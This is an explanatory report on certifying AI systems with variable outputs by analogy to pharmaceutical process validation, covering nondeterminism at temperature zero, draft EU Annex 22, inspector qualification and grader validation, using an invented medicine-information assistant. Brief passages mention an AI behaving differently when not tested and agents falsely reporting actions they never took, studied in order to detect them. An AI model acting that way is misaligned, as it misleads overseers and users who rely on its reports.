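# Certifying AI systems with variable outputs: what pharmaceutical manufacturing validation can and cannot offer

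## What a safety claim about a variable system has to say

Many AI systems, especially language models, can give different answers to the same question. Certifying such a system means vouching that it is safe enough for a given use, and one good answer cannot prove that. The certifier has to state how often the system fails, under what conditions, and how certain that figure is. Drug makers have long had a similar problem. No two batches of a medicine are exactly alike, yet a manufacturer must show, before selling any, that its process will keep producing acceptable ones. The methods for showing this are called process validation, and they are a possible template for AI. Most published work combining the two fields concerns AI used inside drug factories, so applying the methods to AI in general is mostly reasoning by analogy, not established practice.

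The running example is an invented medicine-information assistant that a health service runs to answer questions from the public, such as how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. It consists of a language model, standing instructions, a search tool that fetches the official leaflet for the medicine, and a filter that can block an answer before the user sees it. It gives 10,000 answers a day.

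### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model gives a score to each token in a fixed vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and hands them to a decoder, which picks one. The chosen token joins the text and the cycle starts again. The usual formula for the probabilities is

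p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%; at 0.5 the first rises to 87%. The decoder usually draws at random according to these probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the least likely token still turns up about once in eleven draws, and everything after it may then go differently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a stretch of text only 20 tokens long has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible versions.

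The randomness is partly a choice. An engineer can restart the decoder's random number generator from the same point, or set the temperature to zero so that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. The output would then be deterministic, meaning identical whenever the input is identical, if the scores never changed. But the scores vary slightly because computers round off when they add, so the total depends on the order of addition, which can depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes this effect at temperature zero, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated temperature-zero runs of the same test suite in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages.

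All the variation described above is between repeated runs on a single input, where a run is one execution of the system. This variation matters more for agents, which use a model to take actions as well as write text. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it looks up the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human.

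The assistant's reliability can also vary with the input. It may be dependable on adult doses of paracetamol but poor on doses for a child with kidney disease. Wording can also affect reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" as untrustworthy for real users.

The system itself also changes when the supplier replaces the model, the host moves it to different hardware, or somebody edits the instructions. Some of these changes are invisible from outside. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier for the serving set-up to help them track the changes.

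Keeping these sources of variation apart matters because they require different evidence. Take two assistants that each fail in 2% of runs. The first fails at random, at the same rate on every question. The second answers 98% of questions correctly every time and gets the remaining 2% wrong every time. Asking again will usually get a user of the first assistant a correct answer but will never help a user of the second, whose faults an engineer can find and block. Yet a test that asks each question once gives both about the same score. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about accuracy scores in general and offer a measure that separates the two cases. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Given enough repeats, the first assistant scores about 0.92 and the second scores 1, while a system that is right half the time on every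 question scores 0. A system that is wrong every time also scores 1, so the measure can supplement a failure rate but not replace it. When they applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### What "it passed the test" leaves out

Suppose the health service asks its assistant 300 dosing questions, once each, and pharmacists find no wrong doses in the answers. How strong a safety claim does passing this test support?

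The failure rate is the share of runs, over a stated population of uses, whose output breaks a stated limit. A test of 300 answers with no failures shows only that this rate is below roughly 1%, with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. That 1% is the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would also produce 300 clean answers 22% of the time, and at 10,000 answers a day it would give about 50 bad answers daily.

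Even this holds only if the 300 questions resemble what people ask, and if the system tested is the one the public gets. Pharmacists tend to write test questions more clearly than a worried parent might. A claim that somebody could check, and hold the health service to, would be more like this: "When adults ask version 3.2 of the assistant, on its current hosting set-up, in English about doses of non-prescription medicines, it states a dose above the leaflet's maximum in fewer than 1% of runs, with 95% confidence. This claim expires when the system changes or after six months, whichever comes first."

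| Part of the claim | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.2, present hosting set-up | The evidence may belong to a different system |
| Population of uses | Adults asking in English about doses of non-prescription medicines | Easy questions can stand in for hard ones |
| Attribute | The dose stated in the answer | Nobody knows what the testers looked at |
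| Limit | The leaflet's maximum | "Wrong" means whatever the marker thinks it means |
| Confidence | Failure rate under 1%, at 95% confidence | A lucky small test looks like a large one |
| Period of validity | Until any change, six months at most | Old results vouch for new behaviour |

The limit and the acceptable rate need to be in writing before the test, or the tester can later pick a threshold that the system happens to meet. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this order for AI agents in finance, along with extra runs where results vary or mistakes matter more. It also keeps its measures separate instead of merging them into one score. That seems right for the assistant as well. Each attribute needs its own claim, because a good record on doses doesn't show whether the assistant misses dangerous drug combinations, and an average over the two could hide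 a serious fault in either.

### Verification, validation, qualification, certification

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and in drug manufacturing they are not.

Verification checks a particular result against its specification, as when a pharmacist compares one of the assistant's answers with the leaflet. Validation is evidence that the process behind the results will consistently meet specifications set in advance. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guide tells inspectors to establish, before they examine a process validation, whether later inspection and testing can fully verify the results of the process. If so, validation matters less. But a handful of pharmacists cannot fully verify 10,000 answers a day, so the evidence has to be about the process.

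Qualification, in its basic sense, shows that a piece of equipment suits its intended use and performs properly: that an oven holds its temperature, say. Certification is an accountable person's signed statement. European drug rules use the word narrowly, for the act that precedes the release of a batch; the annex on the subject, which the European Commission's *Public consultation on the revision of EU Commission guidelines* put out for comment in 2013, has the title "Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release". AI has no such settled usage. Here certification will mean that an accountable party signs a claim with the six parts above and stands behind the evidence. (The drug industry is not perfectly tidy about this vocabulary either. What the FDA calls "continued process verification" is a check on a process, not on one result.)

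### The drug makers' approach

Good manufacturing practice, or GMP, is a set of legally enforceable rules for making medicines of consistent quality. The rules cover premises, equipment, staff, raw materials, records and testing. In the United States the FDA writes and enforces them, and calls them "current" good manufacturing practice because methods that were excellent twenty years ago may no longer be good enough. A drug made in breach of GMP counts as "adulterated" because of how it was made, and the FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that the drug itself may have nothing wrong with it. The agency can go to court to have the drug seized without direct evidence of a defect.

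Europe splits the work between EU bodies and national authorities. The European Commission publishes the GMP guidelines in *EudraLex Volume 4*, to which a draft Annex 22 would add guidance on artificial intelligence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) harmonises standards across the EU and coordinates inspections, but national authorities carry them out, according to the EMA's *Compliance*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which began in 1990 as a conference, brings regulators and drug companies together to write common international guidelines. ICH has no inspectors, and its guidelines take effect because regulators adopt them. In Europe, an EMA committee turns each finished text into a European guideline, as the EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* describes.

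The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), the central American document on the subject, defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from the design stage through commercial production, to establish "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Validation has three stages. In process design, the manufacturer uses what it learned in development to define the commercial process. In process qualification, it tests whether that process can reproduce its results at commercial scale, and with rare exceptions it must succeed at this before selling the product. In continued process verification, it keeps collecting data during routine production to show that the process remains in control. Process validation is a legal requirement, but the guidance is a set of recommendations, and a company may take another approach.

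This approach rests on the premise that inspecting the finished product cannot by itself assure quality, so the manufacturer has to build quality in and control each step. One reason is that a small sample can miss rare defects. The FDA gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them nine times out of ten. Testing more tablets would mean destroying more of the medicine. Inspection can also miss defects in the items it covers. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) describes how visual inspection missed a defective weld in an infant warmer, which later failed. Only destructive testing or expensive equipment would have caught the defect.

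One part of the premise is weaker for AI, because reading an answer does not use it up. A developer can run a model a million times for the price of the computing, and a program could even grade every answer before it goes out. But a grader can miss a subtle error, just as an inspector can miss a bad weld, and testing cannot cover a question that nobody has thought to ask. Output testing can therefore provide more of the assurance for AI than it does for tablets, though not all of it.

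The FDA gives manufacturers four tasks concerning variation: understand its sources, detect its presence and degree, understand its effect on the process and the product, and control it in proportion to the risk. These tasks carry over fairly easily to the assistant. Its operator would first list what can vary, including the sampling of tokens, the leaflet that the search tool finds and the model version. The operator would then use repeated runs and logs to measure how much each one varies. The third task is to separate harmless differences in wording, such as "up to four times a day" and "no more than four times daily", from dangerous differences in dose, such as "four" and "eight". It makes sense to decide what to hold fixed only after these three tasks are done. An operator who started by setting the temperature to zero would have controlled one source of variation without knowing whether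 that source caused the wrong doses.

Much of this was already in the 1987 guideline, which stated that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". Its definition of validation required "documented evidence" that a specific process would consistently meet its specifications, and it focused on trial runs, including runs under worst-case conditions, with a fresh validation when something important changed. The main change by 2011 was that the FDA wanted validation to start in development and continue for as long as the product is made, with more weight on statistics and on understanding why a process varies. ISPE's *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a review by the pharmaceutical engineers' society, reports that adoption varies widely between companies and markets, and the customary three trial batches are still expected in many markets.

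### Which part of an AI system is the process?

To apply any of this to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to the manufacturing process. The two candidates are training, which uses data and computing power to produce a model, and the deployed system, which takes in questions and produces answers. The 2011 guidance does not settle this, since it was not written for AI and expressly excludes validation of the computer systems that control factory equipment.

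Training is the obvious candidate for a model's manufacturing process, since most of the model's behaviour comes from it. But process validation depends on repetition, and a developer may train a given large model only once and then copy it exactly, which leaves no second batch to compare with the first. In 1987 the FDA briefly addressed products made individually or on a one-time basis. It said that validation might have limited applicability to them and that the maker would have to test the product itself much more extensively than usual. AI developers likewise test a newly trained model extensively.

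The deployed system fits better, and this report uses it as the default from here on. It produces thousands of answers under nearly the same conditions, so an operator can measure their variation. Its answers reach people and can hurt them. Several sources of variation also lie outside the model, in the search tool, the instructions, the filter and the hosting, where a study of training would miss them. On this reading, each run produces one unit of product, and the model is closer to a piece of equipment, which the operator qualifies for its job and again when it is replaced.

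In another case from the 1987 guideline, a firm made a skin medicine with water from a purifying unit and relied on the unit's own indicator to show when it needed servicing. The indicator measured conductivity and could not detect bacteria, which are prone to grow in such units. The medicine turned out to contain a pathogen. A health service that accepts a model based on its maker's benchmark scores is in much the same position, because the scores may be accurate without measuring the risk of a wrong dose.

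This choice has a drawback. A drug maker usually understands much of why its process behaves as it does, and the FDA cautions that qualification without such understanding may not give adequate assurance. For a language model, much of the relevant knowledge concerns training, and the supplier holds it. Training therefore still matters as a source of evidence about the equipment. It may be more than that for a developer that produces a new fine-tuned version every few weeks by the same recipe. That developer's training is itself a repeated process, so the developer would need to measure how the versions vary and validate that process too.

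## Determinism and the qualification of human inspectors

European regulators have proposed that a model with variable output should have no part in the most important decisions in making a medicine, however well it performs. Their proposal, draft Annex 22, would add six pages on artificial intelligence to the European GMP guidelines. If its reasoning is sound, nobody should try to validate a language model for serious work.

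### What draft Annex 22 allows

EMA's working group of GMP inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the FDA and the British regulator were observers. The public could comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025.

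PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, so they cannot keep learning while in use, and their output must be deterministic. Models that might give different outputs to identical inputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft explicitly applies this to generative AI and language models. A language model could still help with non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

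A static, deterministic model must then pass testing. The manufacturer describes the intended use and expected inputs, and an expert in the process approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The developers must not have used the test data to build the model. Where the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a guess. Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A camera that replaces people who check vials for cracks must find cracks at least as well as they did, so somebody must first measure how well they did. Drapeau, who advises drug manufacturers on AI, says that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating.

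The annex would not apply to the medicine-information assistant, which is not used in manufacturing. But a similar rule for health information would exclude it, however many questions it had answered without error, because it runs on a language model and a wrong dose can hurt someone.

### The argument for the exclusion

The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion. A fair reconstruction, which borrows Drapeau's description of a validated state as "a claim about continuity", goes like this:

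1. Nobody should rely on a model for a critical decision without evidence, gathered beforehand, that it will perform acceptably.
2. That evidence comes from a test on a limited set of inputs.
3. The test is evidence about tomorrow only if tomorrow's system behaves like the one tested.
4. A frozen, deterministic model meets this condition, because it will repeat every answer it gave in the test. A model with variable output may not.
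5. Nothing else can adequately replace that guarantee.
6. Models with variable output therefore have no place in critical decisions.

The first three steps follow the ordinary logic of validation and are hard to fault. The fourth is true, but its guarantee covers only the inputs in the test, and a model in service spends most of its time on other inputs. Predicting how it will perform on those takes statistical inference, whether or not the model is deterministic. The drafters evidently know this, since they want test sets large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". One of the measures they suggest is sensitivity, which for a vial camera would be the share of defective vials it catches, so a deterministic camera with a sensitivity of 98% still misses one defective vial in fifty.

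Determinism also doesn't make an answer right. If a deterministic assistant confuses two strengths of a children's syrup, every parent who types the same question gets the same wrong dose. Determinism guarantees the same output only when the inputs are identical, and even small differences count. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and the same words without the question mark are different inputs, and a deterministic model may answer no to one and yes to the other. Two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical either, so deterministic inspection software can accept the vial on the first pass and reject it on the second. Automated vial inspection is standard in the industry, yet Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, calls it a probabilistic method that is bound to produce some false accepts and false rejects.

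An operator could make a variable model deterministic without making it any safer. If an assistant fails in 2% of runs on every question, fixing its random draws would make it fail every time on about 2% of questions and leave its overall failure rate almost unchanged. Draft Annex 22 would still exclude this assistant because it excludes language models by name, but it introduces that exclusion with "Following the above", where "the above" is the rule about determinism.

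The weakest step is the claim that nothing can replace the guarantee. Drug makers validate variable processes routinely. Drapeau gives the example of potency tests that use living cells. These tests vary by nature, and laboratories control them with acceptance criteria and monitoring. A tester can measure a model's variation in much the same way, by running it repeatedly.

Determinism does make errors easier to investigate. When a deterministic assistant gives a wrong dose, an engineer can reproduce the error, change something, and see whether the error has gone. If a variable assistant gives the wrong dose in only 2% of runs on that question, the engineer needs 149 clean runs after the change to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 2%. Determinism also makes unauthorised changes easier to catch, since any new answer to a stored question means that something has changed. These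 are good reasons to prefer a deterministic system where one is available, but they are reasons of cost and convenience. A manufacturer that is willing to pay for the extra runs can get comparable evidence from a variable system.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The line between deterministic and variable models is also harder to draw than the draft implies. Even at temperature zero, a near-tie between two tokens can go either way, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100, then do the same with a second 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller.

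In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of addition changes from one run to the next mainly because the load on the server varies. A server handles requests in batches, which grow and shrink with demand, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same batch can give the same numbers every time, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, but users cannot control which batch their requests land in. The lab added that the effect is not limited to graphics processors. Another common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they arrive, but Willison (2025) quotes the lab's researchers as finding that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions of this kind.

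*LLM-42* (2026) describes how small differences pass from one layer of the model to the next, and from one token to the next, until the text itself changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, gives a figure of 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

Engineers can fix this by rewriting the kernels so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Morph reports that all runs then match, at an overhead of about 34%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on the lab's work to offer a deterministic mode. By October 2026, *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) was treating batch invariance as a test that new kernels written by a language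 model have to pass.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, a model's output can change when the hardware or software changes, which *God Does Not Play Dice* lists as a separate source of numerical differences. Determinism is therefore a property of the whole installation, and a claim that a model is deterministic is incomplete without a list of what stays fixed. The same language model could be deterministic on the health service's own server and variable on the supplier's cloud, with practically the same failure rate on both, so it would be odd for a safety rule to depend on whether the model is deterministic.

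*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these numerical effects as shifts in the model's token probabilities, which may also affect performance at temperatures above zero. If a health service tests its assistant on a quiet server at night, the server will process requests in small batches, whereas public use will produce large ones. The shifts may well be harmless on average, but running some of the tests under realistic load is an easy precaution.

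### Inspectors who disagree with themselves

GMP has always depended on staff, whose output varies. In an article on ISPE's blog, Klimas asks whether regulators are holding AI to a standard they do not apply to people. Trained inspectors sometimes reach different verdicts on the same item. Manufacturers therefore define good performance, including how many mistakes they will accept, and test each inspector on cases with known answers. They retest periodically and intervene when performance slips. This process is called operator qualification, and Klimas would extend it to AI.

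Under his proposal, the software around the model would still need conventional validation, with the usual access controls, audit trails and change control, and qualification would cover what those leave out. A company that does only the conventional validation, he writes, may end up with "a compliant IT shell wrapped around an unmeasured statistical engine". He also accepts that some uses may have to stay off limits, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch, and automatic controls with neither a person nor an independent check to catch errors.

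The precedent he relies on is the visual inspection of sterile medicines. People look at each vial for particles, cracks and other defects, and they miss some. The standard method for measuring how many they miss goes back to work that Julius Knapp published around 1980. The company puts together a challenge set of containers, some sound and others with defects that range from obvious to barely visible. Several inspectors examine the whole set several times, without knowing which containers are defective. Each container's rejection probability is the fraction of its inspections that ended in rejection. In the usual version, containers with a rejection probability of 70% or more make up the reject zone, those below 30% make up the accept zone, and the rest are grey. A machine then inspects the same set repeatedly. It can pass only if its average rejection probability over the reject zone is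 at least as high as the inspectors' average.

In a small invented example, five inspectors each examine every container ten times, and a machine examines every container 50 times.

| Container | Rejections by people | Rejections by machine | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragment | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | Reject |
| Dark fibre | 45 of 50 (90%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | Reject |
| Small particle near the base | 37 of 50 (74%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | Reject |
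| Faint speck | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | Grey |
| Sound vial | 1 of 50 (2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | Accept |

Over the three containers in the reject zone, the people average 88% and the machine 90%, so the machine passes. But the machine's 135 rejections out of 150, against the people's 132, could easily be luck, and a real test would need many more containers. Averaging also hides the machine's slightly worse result on the small particle, which matters if small particles near the base are the dangerous ones. A full comparison would include false rejects too, since the machine rejected the sound vial twice as often.

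The reject zone consists of the containers that people usually reject. A container with a defect so faint that inspectors nearly always overlook it falls outside the zone, so a machine that also overlooks it is not penalized. This is the same comparison that clause 4.3 of the draft calls for, and it is enough to show "no decrease", but not that the result is good enough. The assistant's operator can do better by checking doses against the leaflet, which shows whether a dose is wrong even when no pharmacist would have noticed.

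The filter is the part of the assistant most like an inspector. The health service could collect 200 answers, plant dose errors in some of them, have several pharmacists read the whole set more than once, and run the filter on the same set. To test the assistant as a whole, it could ask pharmacists and the assistant the same list of questions several times and compare their error rates on each question. Klimas recommends a challenge set like this for AI in general, "designed to expose failure, not to flatter performance" and kept under version control.

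A fair comparison must also account for volume. Suppose pharmacists on a telephone line take 200 calls a day and give a wrong dose in 0.5% of them, or one a day. At the assistant's volume, the same error rate means 50 wrong doses a day. The assistant may still do good on balance if most of its users would otherwise have guessed. But "no worse than a pharmacist" describes the error rate per answer, and the health service also has to decide whether the total number of errors is acceptable.

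### When every copy makes the same mistake

The comparison with people has a weakness, which Klimas partly concedes. He writes that unpredicted behaviour is not necessarily more frequent in AI than in people, but that it can be "more abrupt, more systemic, and harder to anticipate". Twenty copies of a model will all miss the same defects, whereas twenty human inspectors will each miss somewhat different ones.

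The effect shows up when a manufacturer adds a second inspection. Let q be the chance that one look misses a particular defect. If the two looks are otherwise independent, the chance that both miss it is q². Averaged over all the defects, this comes to

mean(q²) = (mean q)² + variance of q.

If each inspection has an independent 10% chance of missing any given defect, two inspections together miss 1% of defects on average. A model that always misses the same one defect in ten also has a 10% miss rate, but a second inspection by that model misses the same defects, so the two together still miss 10%.

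People are not fully independent either, since a hard defect is hard for everyone. In the table, the inspectors miss the three reject-zone defects 0%, 10% and 26% of the time, an average of 12%. Two looks miss 2.6% on average, where equally difficult defects would have given 1.4%. The machine misses them 0%, 0% and 30% of the time, which averages 10%, and two passes through the machine miss 3%. So the machine that beat the inspectors on a single look does slightly worse than they do on two. (The numbers are invented and the gap is small, but a Knapp comparison of averages would never reveal it.)

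Shared errors can also occur in large numbers at once. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and is wrong only about one medicine, which normally accounts for 2% of them. It gives 200 wrong answers on a normal day. If the medicine is in the news and a fifth of the questions are about it, the assistant gives 2,000 wrong answers before anyone has looked at the logs. Fifty pharmacists with the same overall error rate would be very unlikely to all be wrong about that medicine.

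In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a similar problem at a client drug company. The company used an AI tool to sort deviations, meaning departures from procedure, by risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that the tool had never classified a deviation at one site as high-risk until a periodic review compared several months of results. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model did not find words such as "sterile", it scored the deviation as low or medium risk, and some of those should have been high.

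This is a reason to qualify models more strictly than people, but it is not an argument for determinism, since a deterministic model repeats an error every time it gets the same input. A company that tests an inspector on a modest set of containers can rely on long experience of how people fail, for example through tiredness or distraction. It has no such experience of a new model, so the challenge set has to be larger and cover each kind of case separately, and somebody has to look at the outputs in bulk as well as one by one.

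Drapeau makes a better argument for keeping language models out of critical uses by considering how the rest of the draft would apply to them. A company that buys a language model cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. If the company asks the model to explain a decision, the text it gets may have little to do with how the model reached that decision. The model's token probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold based on them may fail to trigger. The supplier may also change a hosted model without the company being able to tell.

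All four problems would remain if the model's output were perfectly repeatable. A small model with some randomness, trained by a manufacturer on its own data, might have none of them. Determinism is therefore a poor proxy for the properties that matter, and a rule that specified those properties would sort models better. Drapeau would qualify a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, rather than try to validate the model alone.

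### Where the rules stand

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. EMA (2026) reports that at a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators present took no position. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters' main task was to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how it affects patients and products and how a manufacturer can reduce the risk.

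EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June and a closed one for the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* event page lists the questions put to experts, starting with how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. Many of the others concern guardrails, which are checks that can block, alter or escalate a model's input or output. EMA asked what evidence would show that a guardrail is reliable, how it stays effective when the underlying model changes, and what happens when it is outside the manufacturer's control. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. These questions are more useful than whether the output repeats. However, the answers came largely from one side, as EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave all six topics to speakers from industry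 and professional associations.

EMA said it expected a report from the workshop, but none appears to have been published yet. The final text of Annex 22 is also late. In February EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, and under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors were to send it to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. By June the planned publication date was early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a data steering group. When Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft and still contained the exclusion.

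By contrast, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decision-making does not require a model to be deterministic. The guidance covers drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, but not medical devices. Drapeau summarises it as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined context of use. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk, which the agency judges by how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model with variable outputs can pass if the evidence is good enough. In 2023 the FDA also published a discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing, which raised issues for comment but set no requirements.

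In the meantime the agency has applied its existing rules. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which, as Drapeau recounts, had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited a regulation on the quality unit's duties that does not mention AI. The inadequate review would have been a violation even if the AI had produced identical documents every time.

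## Critical quality attributes and how behaviour is measured

Anyone who reviews output, whether a factory's quality unit or a pharmacist reading an AI assistant's answers, needs to know which properties to check and what limits apply. Drug makers settle this early, starting with a quality target product profile. The profile describes what the planned medicine is for, how patients take it, how strong it is, how it releases the drug, and how pure and stable it has to be. ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development Q8(R2)* (2009) treats this profile as the basis for designing the product. From it the company derives critical quality attributes, which are physical, chemical, biological or microbiological properties that "should be within an appropriate limit, range, or distribution" to ensure the desired quality.

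The critical quality attributes of a 500 mg paracetamol tablet include strength, uniformity and dissolution; the limits given here are invented for illustration. Strength is the average content, which might have to lie between 475 and 525 mg. Uniformity is how closely single tablets match that average. It needs its own limit because a batch in which half the tablets hold 250 mg and half hold 750 mg still averages 500 mg. Dissolution is how much of the drug dissolves in a given time, say at least 80% in 30 minutes. It matters because a tablet that passes through the gut intact doesn't relieve pain. Other products have other critical attributes, such as how an inhaler's particles move through the air or how well a skin patch sticks. ICH expects the list to change as the company learns which properties matter.

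### From tablets to answers

A target profile for the medicine-information assistant might be that adults who ask about a non-prescription medicine get a plain answer that agrees with the official leaflet, and anyone who describes an overdose gets directions to emergency help. Several attributes follow from this profile, including the doses the assistant states, the drug combinations it warns about and the emergencies it recognises. Suppose the health service requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers state a dose above the labelled maximum. This limit is ten times stricter than the 1% in the earlier sample claim, but it still allows nearly ten such answers a day.

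This attribute is clearly defined because the leaflet and the answer both give a number. It still requires a few decisions in advance, which two pharmacists could probably make in a morning. One is how to score an answer that mentions an excessive dose without recommending it, such as a warning that 16 tablets can damage the liver. Another is which tablet strength to assume, since "two tablets four times a day" may be fine for one strength and too much for another. The third is whether to calculate the failure rate over all answers or only those that mention a dose. If only a third mention one, a rate of 1 in 1,000 across all answers is 3 in 1,000 among those that do.

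They could not do the same for manipulation. If a user is thinking of stopping a medicine and the assistant dwells on the worst possible outcome, whether that is manipulation or sound advice depends on what the user already knew, what the assistant left out and, on some accounts, what it was trying to achieve. Honesty raises similar problems, including whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 specialists for *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. They concluded that some aspects of performance are objective while others depend on context, so validation takes judgement as well as measurement.

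Experts disagree even about fairly concrete criteria. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted a set of health consultations for Japan and had pairs of physicians independently judge whether an AI response met each written criterion. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51 (on this measure of agreement, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). A limit of 1 in 1,000 is hard to verify for an attribute on which judges disagree about one time in four.

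Some parts of honesty can be defined precisely, though. If the assistant claims to have checked the leaflet and the log contains no search, the claim is false. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors of this kind in records of AI agents' work on patient files, so that the agent reported an order it had never placed. A simple rule-based program caught all 60 of these errors.

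Drug makers use substitutes like this too. ICH lets them test how quickly a tablet disintegrates instead of how quickly the drug dissolves, if the tablet disintegrates quickly and the drug is highly soluble. But a chemist can measure both properties on the same tablets and show that they are correlated. Manipulation has no agreed direct measurement to compare a substitute with. The health service should therefore certify the narrow property as "does not claim to have read a leaflet it did not open", not as "honest". It can still ask people to review answers for manipulation, but it should report their conclusions as judgements, not as a failure rate.

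### Validating the grader

A limit is useful only if the test behind it is reliable, so drug makers also validate their laboratory methods. ICH guideline Q2(R2) (ICH, 2023) covers this validation. Accuracy is how close a result comes to the true value. A laboratory checks it by testing a reference material of known content, or by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample ("spiking") and measuring how much the method finds. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. Specificity means that the method responds to the intended substance and not to something else in the sample. For impurities, the laboratory also needs to know the detection limit, which is the smallest amount the method can detect.

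The health service would use an automated grader, often a language model, to mark as many answers as the assistant produces. The concepts in ICH Q2(R2) fit such graders well, although ICH did not write the guideline for them.

| Property | Tablet laboratory | Grader for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Result on a sample of known strength | Share of planted dose errors it flags, and share of good answers it wrongly flags |
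| Precision | Scatter across repeats, days, analysts and laboratories | Whether an answer gets the same verdict again, on another day or another server |
| Specificity | Other ingredients do not disturb the result | Length, tone and confident wording do not change the verdict |
| Detection limit | Smallest amount of impurity found | Smallest overdose found: ten times the maximum, or one tablet too many |

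(Statisticians use "specificity" for something else, the share of good items that a test passes. The false-alarm rate, the share of good items that it wrongly flags, avoids the confusion.)

Ghafouri's experiment is close to a spiking study. It used 193 correct records of work in a simulated hospital system and 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six language models with downloadable weights, none among the strongest available, graded the originals and the copies separately. Each model's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of matching originals it flagged, so a model that flagged everything would score zero.

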